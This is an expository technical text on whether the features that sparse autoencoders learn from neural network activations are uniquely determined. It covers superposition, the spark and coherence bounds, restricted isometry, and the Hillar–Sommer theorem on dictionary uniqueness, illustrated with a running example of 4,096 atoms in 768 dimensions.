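# Identifiability of Sparse Features from Neural Network Activations

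## What it means for features to be recoverable from activations

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called its activation. A language model produces one activation per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to read these vectors as lists of features, meaning properties such as "this text is in French" or "this word is inside brackets". Many of them assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is a sum of a fairly small number of these directions.

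Even if a model represents features as directions in activation space, the activations alone may not be enough to determine those directions. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Researchers are justified in speaking of "the" features of a model only if the directions are identifiable. Otherwise, the list of features a researcher extracts is one of several that fit the same activations equally well.

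### The linear model and superposition

Write x for an activation with d numbers in it. The assumption is then

x = Az,

where A is a matrix with d rows and n columns and z is a list of n numbers. A is the dictionary. Each of its columns is an atom, the direction of one feature, and z is the code, which specifies how much of each atom goes into x. The support of a code is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients, and a code is k-sparse if its support has at most k members. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, give a small example for a vector that represents the word "apple": 0.22 of a "mobile&IT" direction, 0.16 of "fruit", 0.11 of "organism", 0.09 of "dessert", and 0.42 of everything else. The features may be complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature values to activation, is linear, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues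 (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Real activations fit the equation only approximately, so practical versions add an offset and an error term.

The equation allows n to exceed d. In superposition, a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions, so the atoms cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition deliberately by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

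Sparsity matters because overlapping atoms interfere only when several are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension as x = z₁ − z₂. A decoder that maps positive x to the first feature and negative x to the second is right except when both are on. In that case x is 0, as it is when neither is on, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. If each feature is on independently 1% of the time, both are on once in 10,000 inputs.

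The running example from here on has activations with 768 dimensions (the width of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model), a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, and 40 atoms active at once. These sizes are realistic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) does most of its detailed analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 features, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a dictionary for GPT-4o with 64 features active per token. The example has a little over five atoms per dimension, with just under 1% of them active on any input. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose the 40 active atoms, but each choice covers only a 40-dimensional slice of the 768-dimensional space, and a vector picked at random would lie in none of these slices. So if activations really are 40-sparse in some dictionary, that is a strong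 regularity, and any hope of recovering the dictionary depends on it.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained network neither A nor z is known. The usual tool for estimating both is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes activations as input and tries to output the same activations after passing them through a sparse code. It has two parts. In the standard version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use as a baseline in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder computes

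z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the decoder computes the reconstruction

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The columns of W_dec are the learned dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A larger λ makes the codes sparser but the reconstruction worse. The L1 penalty also has the unwanted effect of shrinking every active coefficient towards zero. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the rest to zero, and they train on reconstruction error alone.

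Many researchers call the learned units "latents" and reserve "feature" for whatever the network itself represents. The separate terms are useful because it is unclear whether latents and features coincide.

An SAE's encoder is deliberately crude. It multiplies the activations by a matrix and applies a threshold, whereas classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every data point. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods but abandoned them, partly because an SAE scales easily to very large datasets (they trained theirs on 8 billion activations) and partly because they worried that a stronger solver might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

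Sparse dictionary learning is much older than language models. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modelled patches of photographs as weighted sums of basis functions, which they chose to give accurate reconstructions with sparse weights. The 192 functions they learned from 16-by-16-pixel patches were mostly small oriented patterns, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. In about the earliest test of feature recovery, they also built artificial images from known sparse components and confirmed that the algorithm found those components. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) dealt with overcomplete dictionaries, which have more basis functions, or atoms, than dimensions. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the activations of BERT, a Google language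 model, and found among other things an atom for "left" in the sense of "departed". After *Toy Models of Superposition* gave a reason to expect overcomplete dictionaries in neural networks, Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* showed that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with an L1 penalty could recover known features from synthetic activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues then applied the method to real language models, and within a year Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

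### Why accurate reconstruction settles nothing

It is tempting to think that a dictionary which reproduces the activations must be close to the right one. A line of algebra rules this out. Let M be any invertible n-by-n matrix. Then

Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z).

For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary AM with codes M⁻¹z gives the same activations as the dictionary A with codes z. In the running setting, M has nearly 17 million entries, and almost any choice of values for them produces another dictionary with zero error.

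Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures of features. In two dimensions, let the cat atom be (1, 0) and the car atom (0, 1). A picture with only a cat in it, at strength 3, has the activation (3, 0), and one with only a car, at strength 2, has (0, 2). With the mixed atoms (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, the first picture gets the code (1.5, 1.5) and the second gets (1, −1). Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. The only visible difference is that the original atoms need one nonzero coefficient per picture and the mixed ones need two, and sparse methods rely on this difference. It depends on the data, however. If every picture contained both a cat and a car, in varying amounts, both dictionaries would need two coefficients nearly all the time, and counting coefficients would not distinguish them.

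The individual coordinates of the activation do not identify the features either. For word embeddings, Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying the vectors by a random invertible matrix, and the weights that read them by its inverse, gives a network that computes the same function in different coordinates.

When there are more atoms than dimensions, an activation does not determine a unique code, even for a fixed dictionary. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the code z can change in at least 3,328 independent directions without changing the activation x. Every activation therefore has infinitely many exact codes, nearly all of them dense.

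Requiring sparsity as well as accuracy helps recover features, but the number of latents must also be limited. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely through the space, "while being completely structure-less and uninteresting".

### What stays free, and what "identifiable" means

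Some ambiguity remains even in the best case. Renumbering the atoms and their coefficients together, or doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficient, changes neither the activation nor the number of nonzero coefficients, so neither more data nor a sparsity requirement can rule out such changes. They correspond to matrices M with exactly one nonzero entry in each row and each column. Any other M makes some code less sparse, because its inverse has a column with at least two nonzero entries, which turns a code that used a single atom into one that uses several.

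Researchers usually fix the scale of atoms by convention. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every atom because training could otherwise make the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller, which would shrink the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) imposes unit length for the same reason. The sign remains ambiguous, since −a with coefficient −c contributes the same as a with coefficient c. Requiring nonnegative coefficients fixes the sign, but a feature that runs in both directions then needs two opposite atoms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites findings that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs.

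A dictionary A and a probability distribution over codes together imply a distribution over activations, which is all that unlimited data would reveal. Under a given set of assumptions about A and the codes, the dictionary is identifiable if any two dictionaries that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution over activations differ only in the order and scaling of their atoms. Without any assumptions, identifiability fails, as the algebra above shows. Identifiability is a property of the model and its assumptions, so it does not depend on the quality of the training procedure.

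### Five claims that sound alike

"The SAE recovered the model's features" could mean at least five things:

1. Each activation has only one sparse code in a given dictionary.
2. The data fix one dictionary.
3. Some algorithm can find that dictionary in a reasonable time.
4. Repeated training finds the same dictionary, and the same codes.
5. The network itself uses those features in its computation.

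Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about reconstructing sparse vectors from few measurements, studies when codes are unique. It assumes A is known, and uniqueness depends on properties of A such as its spark or the restricted isometry property. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) points out that A is unknown for a neural network, so interpretability needs dictionary learning and a proof that the dictionary is unique. Identifiability, as defined above, refers to the uniqueness of the dictionary.

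A proof that a dictionary is unique can work by comparing two dictionaries that both fit the activations, without showing how to find either. Even when the dictionary is known, finding the sparsest exact code is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every dictionary and input. Theorems about efficient recovery add assumptions that make the typical case easier than the worst case.

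Experimenters can check agreement between training runs more directly than the other claims, because doing so requires no knowledge of the true features. Nelson and colleagues define agreement to mean that two SAEs, trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, should have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes after some reordering and flipping of signs. They call this a prerequisite for recovering true features. That must be right for a trained SAE, since two dictionaries that differ by more than reordering and rescaling cannot both be the true one. But agreement does not prove that the dictionary is correct, because both runs may share a bias towards the same wrong one. Runs may also disagree even when the data determine a single best dictionary, because training got stuck at different solutions before reaching it. A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable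 codes either. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data to the same accuracy but activates different atoms on a nonzero share of inputs.

The claims so far concern only the distribution of x, whereas the claim that the network uses a feature also concerns its later layers. A layer might contain a perfectly identifiable direction for the language of the text that no later layer uses. To show use, an experimenter has to change the feature and observe the effect on the output. Shi and colleagues accordingly put identification and causal use at separate levels in their scale of claims about features. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

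People who hope to find "the" features of a model often want more than uniqueness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no needed feature is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones), and argue that SAEs do not find such a set. A uniqueness result covers only the first of these properties, and often only for a number of atoms chosen in advance. The data could determine one best dictionary with 4,096 atoms and a quite different one with 32,768. Both would be unique at their own size, but uniqueness alone would give no reason to call either of them the features of the model.

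## When a known dictionary gives each activation one sparse code

Suppose a researcher has the right dictionary A and wants the code for an activation x. If A is overcomplete, infinitely many codes reproduce x. Only one of these codes is k-sparse under a condition that is easy to state but hard to check.

### The spark theorem

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that they add up to the zero vector with coefficients that are not all zero. The theorem is that every k-sparse code is the only k-sparse code for its activation exactly when

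spark(A) > 2k.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) give the argument for one direction in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*. Suppose two different k-sparse codes z and z′ produce the same activation, so A(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ is nonzero and has at most 2k nonzero entries, at most k from each code. So some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, and the spark is at most 2k.

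*Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) gives the converse. If the spark is at most 2k, some weighted sum of 2k or fewer atoms, with nonzero weights, equals zero. Splitting this sum into two groups of at most k terms and moving one group to the other side of the equation gives two k-sparse codes that use different atoms but produce the same activation.

A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has spark 3, because no two of them are parallel but the third is the sum of the first two. The spark is more than 2, so 1-sparse codes are unique, but it is less than 4, so 2-sparse codes are not. For example, the activation (2, 1) can be written as 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1), as 1·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1), or as 2·(1, 1) − 1·(0, 1). If the atoms stand for "cat", "car" and "cat and car together", the activation doesn't determine whether the combination is present as a separate feature.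 Most sparse autoencoders require nonnegative coefficients, which rules out only the last of the three codes.

Bruckstein and colleagues give a slightly stronger version of the theorem, in which a code with fewer than spark(A)/2 nonzero entries is the sparsest of all exact codes. A researcher who finds such a code can therefore stop searching. They find this surprising, because in most combinatorial problems one can check only that small changes to a solution do not improve it.

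The spark cannot exceed d + 1, since any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. A dictionary with random entries reaches this maximum with probability 1, because d random atoms are dependent only if one of them falls exactly in the subspace that the others span, which has probability zero. In the running example, such a dictionary has a spark of 769, so codes are unique up to k = 384, far above the 40 active atoms.

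However, a trained dictionary need not be generic. Many contain pairs of roughly opposite atoms, and an exactly opposite pair would reduce the spark to 2. The spark is also hard to check. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) proved in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* that computing it is NP-hard.

### A guarantee from pairs of atoms

Coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, written μ, and for 4,096 atoms it takes about 8.4 million comparisons. It also gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose p atoms of unit length satisfy c₁a₁ + … + c_p a_p = 0, and let c₁ be the coefficient with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with a₁ leaves c₁ plus p − 1 other terms, each at most μ|c₁| in size. These terms have to cancel c₁, so (p − 1)μ ≥ 1, which means p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is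 therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and the spark theorem turns this into Donoho and Elad's guarantee: a k-sparse code is unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

Under the same inequality, simple algorithms are also guaranteed to find the code. One of them, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the atom most strongly correlated with x, fits its coefficient, and subtracts the result. It then repeats this on what is left, refitting all the chosen coefficients each time. Let c be the size of the largest coefficient in the true code. The corresponding atom has a correlation with x of at least c(1 − (k − 1)μ), because each of the other k − 1 active atoms can reduce it by at most cμ. An inactive atom has a correlation of at most ckμ. The first bound exceeds the second exactly when k < ½(1 + 1/μ), so the algorithm picks an active atom. What is left is again a combination of the same k atoms, so the same argument applies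 at the next step. Bruckstein and colleagues also prove that basis pursuit, which looks for the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, succeeds under the same condition. Both algorithms are fast, so codes this sparse can be found efficiently even though the general problem is NP-hard.

The weakness of the guarantee is that coherence cannot be very small. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the Welch bound is

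μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

The lower bound on the largest absolute cosine between atoms follows from the n-by-n table of their inner products. This table has rank at most d and ones on its diagonal, so its squared entries sum to at least n²/d. The diagonal contributes n to that sum, so the average squared cosine over the other n(n − 1) entries is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest absolute cosine is at least the square root of that average.

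With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the bound is √(3,328 / (768 × 4,095)), or about 0.033. For random atoms, a typical pair has a cosine of about 1/√768 = 0.036, but the largest of the 8.4 million cosines is about 5.3 times that, or 0.19. These values give the following thresholds.

| Condition on the dictionary | Value | Codes certainly unique up to |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by its spark | spark 769 | k = 384 |
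| Lowest conceivable coherence | μ ≈ 0.033 | k = 15 |
| Random atoms, by their coherence | μ ≈ 0.19 | k = 3 |

The first and last rows can describe the same dictionary. With 40 active atoms, the running example is well within the spark guarantee but has far too many active atoms for either coherence guarantee to apply. If a trained dictionary has a nearly opposite pair of atoms, μ is close to 1 and the coherence guarantee covers only k = 1.

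### Why the guarantees differ so much

Coherence is the largest overlap between any two atoms, and the proof treats every overlap as if it were that large and every contribution had the same sign. If x is a sum of 40 random atoms, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1, the worst-case interference in its correlation with one further atom is 40 × 0.19 = 7.6. Typically the overlaps are nearer 0.036 and have mixed signs, so their contributions largely cancel and the interference is around √40 × 0.036 = 0.23.

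For some dictionaries, though, sparse codes stop being unique as soon as the coherence guarantee ends. In four dimensions, take the four axes together with ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). The coherence is ½, so the guarantee covers only k = 1. 2-sparse codes are not unique, because the first two axes add up to (1, 1, 0, 0) and so do the first two of the other vectors. Eight random atoms in four dimensions would usually have a higher coherence, but they would have spark 5 and unique 2-sparse codes. The same construction in 1,024 dimensions has spark 64, while a generic dictionary has spark 1,025.

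Bruckstein and colleagues remark that dictionaries which attain the Welch bound have the largest possible spark, but this does not hold in general. Kümmerle and Mixon (2026) point out in *Explicit restricted isometries* that minimising coherence often produces linearly dependent sets of only about √d atoms. They also prove that, as dictionaries grow with many more atoms than dimensions, a method that uses the sizes of the cosines between atoms but ignores their signs cannot certify that the dictionary nearly preserves the lengths of k-sparse codes once k reaches the order of d^(2/3). The coherence argument works only up to k near √d. A proof for k close to d has to use cancellation between positive and negative cosines.

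Bruckstein and colleagues measured the gap between guaranteed and actual recovery using a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its spark is 101, so codes with up to 50 active atoms are unique. Its coherence is 0.424, which guarantees recovery only for codes with one active atom. They generated 100 random codes for each number of active atoms and tried to recover them from the activations. Orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit both succeeded up to 26 active atoms. Because the codes and dictionary were random, this result describes typical cases. A trained dictionary with clusters of similar atoms could do worse.

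### Restricted isometry and noise

These results assume that x = Az holds exactly, which it does not for real activations. The spark theorem does not guarantee that the code is stable under even slight noise. For example, the atoms (1, 0), (1, 0.01) and (0, 1) have spark 3, so 1-sparse codes are unique. But moving the activation from (1, 0) to (1, 0.01), a change of one percent, switches the code from the first atom to the second. This can happen because the spark depends on whether atoms are linearly independent, not on how close together they are.

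Candes and Tao's restricted isometry property measures this closeness. The constant δ_k is the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

holds for every k-sparse z. A small δ_k means that the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every k-sparse code. If δ_2k < 1, no nonzero 2k-sparse vector maps to zero, so the spark exceeds 2k and k-sparse codes are unique.

The gain is that the constant also limits the damage from noise. Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ both reproduce x to within an error of ε. Then Az and Az′ are at most 2ε apart, and since z − z′ is 2k-sparse,

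‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ_2k).

Only the left half of the definition is needed here. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) includes only that half in its formal version of the hypothesis that models represent features linearly, requiring ‖Az‖ ≥ γ‖z‖ for all 2k-sparse z, with a fixed γ > 0. Any dictionary whose spark exceeds 2k satisfies this condition for some positive γ, because there are only finitely many supports, but γ may be very small. In the example with the two close atoms, it is about 0.007 for k = 1, and the code can move more than a hundred times as far as the activation. For noisy data, the size of γ or δ_2k therefore matters far more than the spark.

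Low coherence also gives some protection against noise. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) showed in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that recovery can be stable when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary is favourable. Coherence bounds the restricted isometry constant through δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ. Replacing k with 2k and requiring the bound to be below 1 gives the earlier condition k < ½(1 + 1/μ), now with a noise bound. At the lowest conceivable coherence in the running example, two codes that fit equally well can differ by up to about 8 times the noise when k = 15, and by less than 3 times the noise when k = 8.

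Restricted isometry also makes efficient recovery possible. Tillmann and Pfetsch cite the result that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if δ_2k < √2 − 1 (about 0.41). Bruckstein and colleagues state that a noise-tolerant version of basis pursuit is stable under the same condition.

Random dictionaries have the restricted isometry property at much higher k than can be certified from coherence. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020), in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*, give the range as k up to the order of d/log n, compared with √d for coherence. But these are only growth rates, and the constants are poor. For two atoms per dimension, Candes and Tao could guarantee recovery only when at most 0.023% of the atoms are active, which is less than one atom in 4,096. They call their figures overly pessimistic. In their experiments, basis pursuit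 worked until about 17% of the atoms were active.

The constant is also very hard to check for a given dictionary. For k = 40, the condition covers every set of 80 atoms, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ of them. A typical set of 80 random atoms changes the length of a code by at most about a third, which is harmless, but a single bad set can make the constant too large. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing δ_k is NP-hard. Ding and colleagues give evidence that even for random dictionaries, certifying the property beyond k of about √d takes time that grows roughly like n to the power k²/d. A dictionary drawn at random will probably satisfy the condition, but there is no such assurance for a trained one, so Nelson and colleagues measure a weaker version on trained sparse autoencoders, restricted to combinations of atoms that occur in the data.

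### How many dimensions sparse codes need

Compressed sensing theory condenses these results into a rule for the number of dimensions. In the form that Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give it, adapted to the letters used here, accurate recovery of k-sparse codes is possible with a suitable dictionary if

d ≥ C k log(n/k),

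where C is a constant that does not depend on the sizes and log is the natural logarithm. Random dictionaries are suitable with very high probability.

The number of dimensions has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of active atoms, but only with the logarithm of the total number of atoms. Doubling the dictionary requires Ck log 2 more dimensions, or about 28C when k is 40, whether it starts with 4,096 atoms or 4 million. A layer can therefore hold exponentially many features in superposition and still allow recovery, provided few are active at once. Exact uniqueness alone would require even fewer dimensions, since a generic dictionary of any size has unique codes up to k = d/2. The logarithmic factor is needed for an efficient algorithm to find the codes and for the codes to survive noise.

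In the running example, k log(n/k) is about 185, so 768 dimensions are enough if C is at most 4.1. The value of C depends on how strong a recovery guarantee one wants. Bruckstein and colleagues describe a sharp transition for random dictionaries and typical codes. Basis pursuit almost always finds the sparsest code when k is below d/(2 log(n/d)), which is about 229 here, and almost always fails above it. The formula is accurate only when atoms vastly outnumber dimensions, so 229 is a rough figure with five atoms per dimension, but the example's 40 active atoms are comfortably below it. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) extends recovery to vectors that are only approximately sparse.

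The rule assumes a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each activation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, analysed a decoder that must instead read off each coefficient with a single inner product. The number of dimensions then has to grow almost with the square of k. About k² log n dimensions suffice, and about (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary, up to constants that depend on the accuracy required. The extra dimensions are needed to limit the worst-case interference behind the coherence bound, because a linear reading cannot subtract what the other active atoms contribute. In a related setting, where features are simply on or off, adding an offset and an activation function does not help much. Their lower bound applies only when n is well above 5k³, which for k = 40 would mean more than 320,000 atoms, so it does not settle the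 case of 4,096 atoms. Still, the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder is a decoder of this limited kind, so it can miss a unique code that basis pursuit would find.

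## When the data fix the dictionary itself

When both the dictionary and the codes are unknown, the spark condition no longer guarantees uniqueness on its own. The data must also contain the right combinations of atoms.

To see why, take a dictionary with atoms a₁, a₂ and so on, and make a rival by replacing a₂ with a₁ + a₂. Because

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ − z₂)a₁ + z₂(a₁ + a₂),

an activation that uses both atoms needs no more than two coefficients for them in the rival dictionary. An activation that uses a₂ without a₁ needs one coefficient more than before. If it had k active atoms in the original dictionary, it has k + 1 in the rival, which breaks the sparsity limit. Only activations of this last kind count against the rival. Data that contain enough different combinations of atoms, with enough different coefficients, to exclude every rival meet the condition of richness.

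### The uniqueness theorem

Hillar and Sommer proved that the spark condition and richness are together sufficient to determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its atoms. Suppose that spark(A) > 2k and that the activations come from a rich enough set of k-sparse codes. If another dictionary B with the same number of atoms also reproduces every activation exactly from k-sparse codes, then B has the same atoms as A, up to order and scale, and its codes are the original codes with the corresponding reordering and rescaling.

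The theorem assumes nothing else about B, which improves on an earlier result by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. According to Hillar and Sommer, the older theorem required B to satisfy the spark condition too, and it restricted the codes of both dictionaries. Every code had to have exactly k nonzero coefficients, every possible support had to occur at least k + 1 times, and k + 1 activations could lie in a common k-dimensional subspace only if they shared a support. Cohen and Gillis (2018) object in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that this last requirement "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start".

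The restrictions on B matter in practice. A researcher who has trained one dictionary wants to exclude all others that fit as well, including those with dependent atoms, and ordinary training does not force the learned dictionary to satisfy the spark condition. Under Hillar and Sommer's theorem, any algorithm that reproduces rich enough data exactly, using at most k of n atoms for each data point, has found the true dictionary, regardless of how it arrived at its answer.

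### The proof for one active atom

When k = 1, n activations are enough, one for each atom. Let the activations be the atoms a₁, …, aₙ themselves. Since B reproduces each of them with a single atom,

aᵢ = cᵢ b_π(i),

where π(i) is the index of the atom that B uses for activation i and cᵢ is its coefficient. None of the cᵢ is zero, because then aᵢ would be zero, which the spark condition excludes. Now suppose B used the same atom for two activations, so that π(i) = π(j). Then aᵢ and aⱼ would both be multiples of that atom and therefore parallel to each other. Two parallel atoms would make the spark 2, but it exceeds 2k = 2. So B uses a different atom for every activation, and since it has only n atoms, it uses all of them. The map π is a reordering and the cᵢ are changes of scale.

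### The proof for several active atoms

When k atoms are active and k is greater than one, the activations lie in k-dimensional subspaces, one for every set of k atoms, instead of along single atoms. The proof first shows that the two dictionaries have the same subspaces and then recovers the atoms from how the subspaces intersect.

Suppose k = 2 and the atoms are the three axes of ordinary space. Every 2-sparse activation then lies in one of three planes, each containing two of the axes, like the floor and two adjoining walls of a room. If each plane contains enough activations, any other dictionary that fits the data must have these three planes among those spanned by pairs of its atoms. Each pair of planes meets in a line, and these three lines give the directions of the original atoms.

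Hillar and Sommer use the pigeonhole principle to match the subspaces in general. Let C(n,k) be the number of possible supports, i.e. the number of ways to choose k atoms out of n. For each support S of A, they take k·C(n,k) codes whose coefficients are in general position, meaning that any k of the codes are linearly independent. The rival dictionary B has only C(n,k) supports, so at least k of the resulting activations must share a support S′ in B. Those k activations are independent by the spark condition, so they span the k-dimensional subspace of S. They also lie in the subspace of S′, which has dimension at most k, so the two subspaces are the same.

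Different supports of A have different subspaces, again by the spark condition, so this matching pairs the supports of A and B one to one. To get from subspaces to atoms, suppose a vector lies in the subspaces of two supports S and T of A. It has a k-sparse code on S and a k-sparse code on T, and these are the same because k-sparse codes are unique. That code can only use atoms that belong to both S and T, so the intersection of the two subspaces is the span of the shared atoms.

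Any k − 1 atoms of B can be extended by one more atom in two different ways. This gives two k-dimensional subspaces of B, each of which matches a subspace of A. Their intersection contains the span of the k − 1 chosen atoms. It is also the span of the atoms of A that two different supports share, and there are at most k − 1 of those. Hence each set of k − 1 atoms of B spans the same subspace as some set of k − 1 atoms of A. Repeating this step lowers the dimension by one each time until only lines remain, and the argument for k = 1 then shows that the atoms agree. By the spark theorem, the codes agree as well.

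A learned dictionary can be correct in this sense even if its atoms look like noise. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16-by-16-pixel patches of photographs to half as many numbers. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked like noise. But when the experimenters correlated the codes with the original patches, the oriented patterns familiar from sparse coding of whole images reappeared, so the codes had survived the compression. Similarly, the 768 numbers that make up a direction in a network's activation space can't be interpreted by themselves, and researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

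### How much data the theorem asks for

The pigeonhole argument requires k·C(n,k) activations for each of C(n,k) supports, so k·C(n,k)² in all, or about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ in the running example. The count is so large partly because the theorem's single list of codes works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition.

If the dictionary is fixed before the coefficients are drawn at random, Hillar and Sommer need only k + 1 activations per support, or (k + 1)·C(n,k) in total. With probability one, any k + 1 of these activations are linearly dependent only if they all have the same support in A. Any k + 1 activations that share a support in B lie in a k-dimensional subspace and are therefore dependent, so they also share a support in A. Since only k + 1 activations have any given support in A, at most k + 1 can share a support in B. There are (k + 1)·C(n,k) activations and only C(n,k) possible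 supports, so each support in B must be used by exactly k + 1 activations, all with the same support in A. The corresponding subspaces therefore match, and the rest of the proof is the same.

For the running example, this gives 41 × 3 × 10⁹⁶, or about 10⁹⁸ activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion, which is too few by a factor of about 10⁸⁸. More text of the usual kind would not satisfy the theorem's conditions either, because every set of 40 features has to occur, including nonsensical combinations that no text would activate.

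The theorem shows that nothing in the sparse linear model itself prevents the data from fixing the dictionary, but it doesn't show that any actual dataset does so. These counts are sufficient, but probably very far from necessary. Counting equations and unknowns gives a rough lower bound. Each activation supplies 768 equations and introduces 40 unknown coefficients, which leaves 728 equations to determine the dictionary. The dictionary has 4,096 × 767 unknowns once the atoms have unit length, so at least about 4,300 activations are necessary in general. This is far below 10⁹⁸, and Hillar and Sommer note that in computer experiments dictionary learning succeeds with less data than their bounds require.

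### Fewer combinations, noise and surplus atoms

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relaxed most of these demands. Their main observation is that isolating an atom does not take every combination. It takes a collection of supports in which, for each atom, the supports containing it have no other atom in common. (They also assume that every atom appears in the same number of supports, r.)

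Such collections can be small. If the 4,096 atoms are arranged in a circle and only runs of 40 neighbours are allowed, there are 4,096 possible supports instead of 10⁹⁶. The 40 runs that contain a given atom have no other atom in common. If 64 atoms are active at once, the atoms can be placed in a 64-by-64 grid, with each row and each column as a support. These 128 supports are enough, because each atom is the only one in both its row and its column.

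This removes the need for absurd combinations, but the amount of data required is still impractical. The rival dictionary may use any support, so the pigeonhole step requires more than (k − 1)·C(n,k) activations on each of the allowed supports. For the circular arrangement the total is about 5 × 10¹⁰¹, well below 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ but still above the count for random coefficients. The total is polynomial in n only if k stays fixed as n grows, or if the rival's codes are also limited to a polynomial number of supports. In simulations with small collections of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the chance of success approached certainty with a small fraction of the samples needed to guarantee it. They leave open how many samples the problem actually requires.

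Restricting the supports also weakens the theorem's condition on the dictionary. The atoms in any two supports that occur must together be linearly independent, but other sets of atoms may be dependent. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms: the first five coordinate axes e₁, …, e₅, and v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. These atoms have spark 4, which is too low for k = 2. But if the atoms are arranged in a circle and only neighbouring pairs occur, sufficiently rich data still determine the dictionary. Individual sparse codes may remain ambiguous even though the dictionary is unique, since v − e₅ is the same activation as e₁ + e₃.

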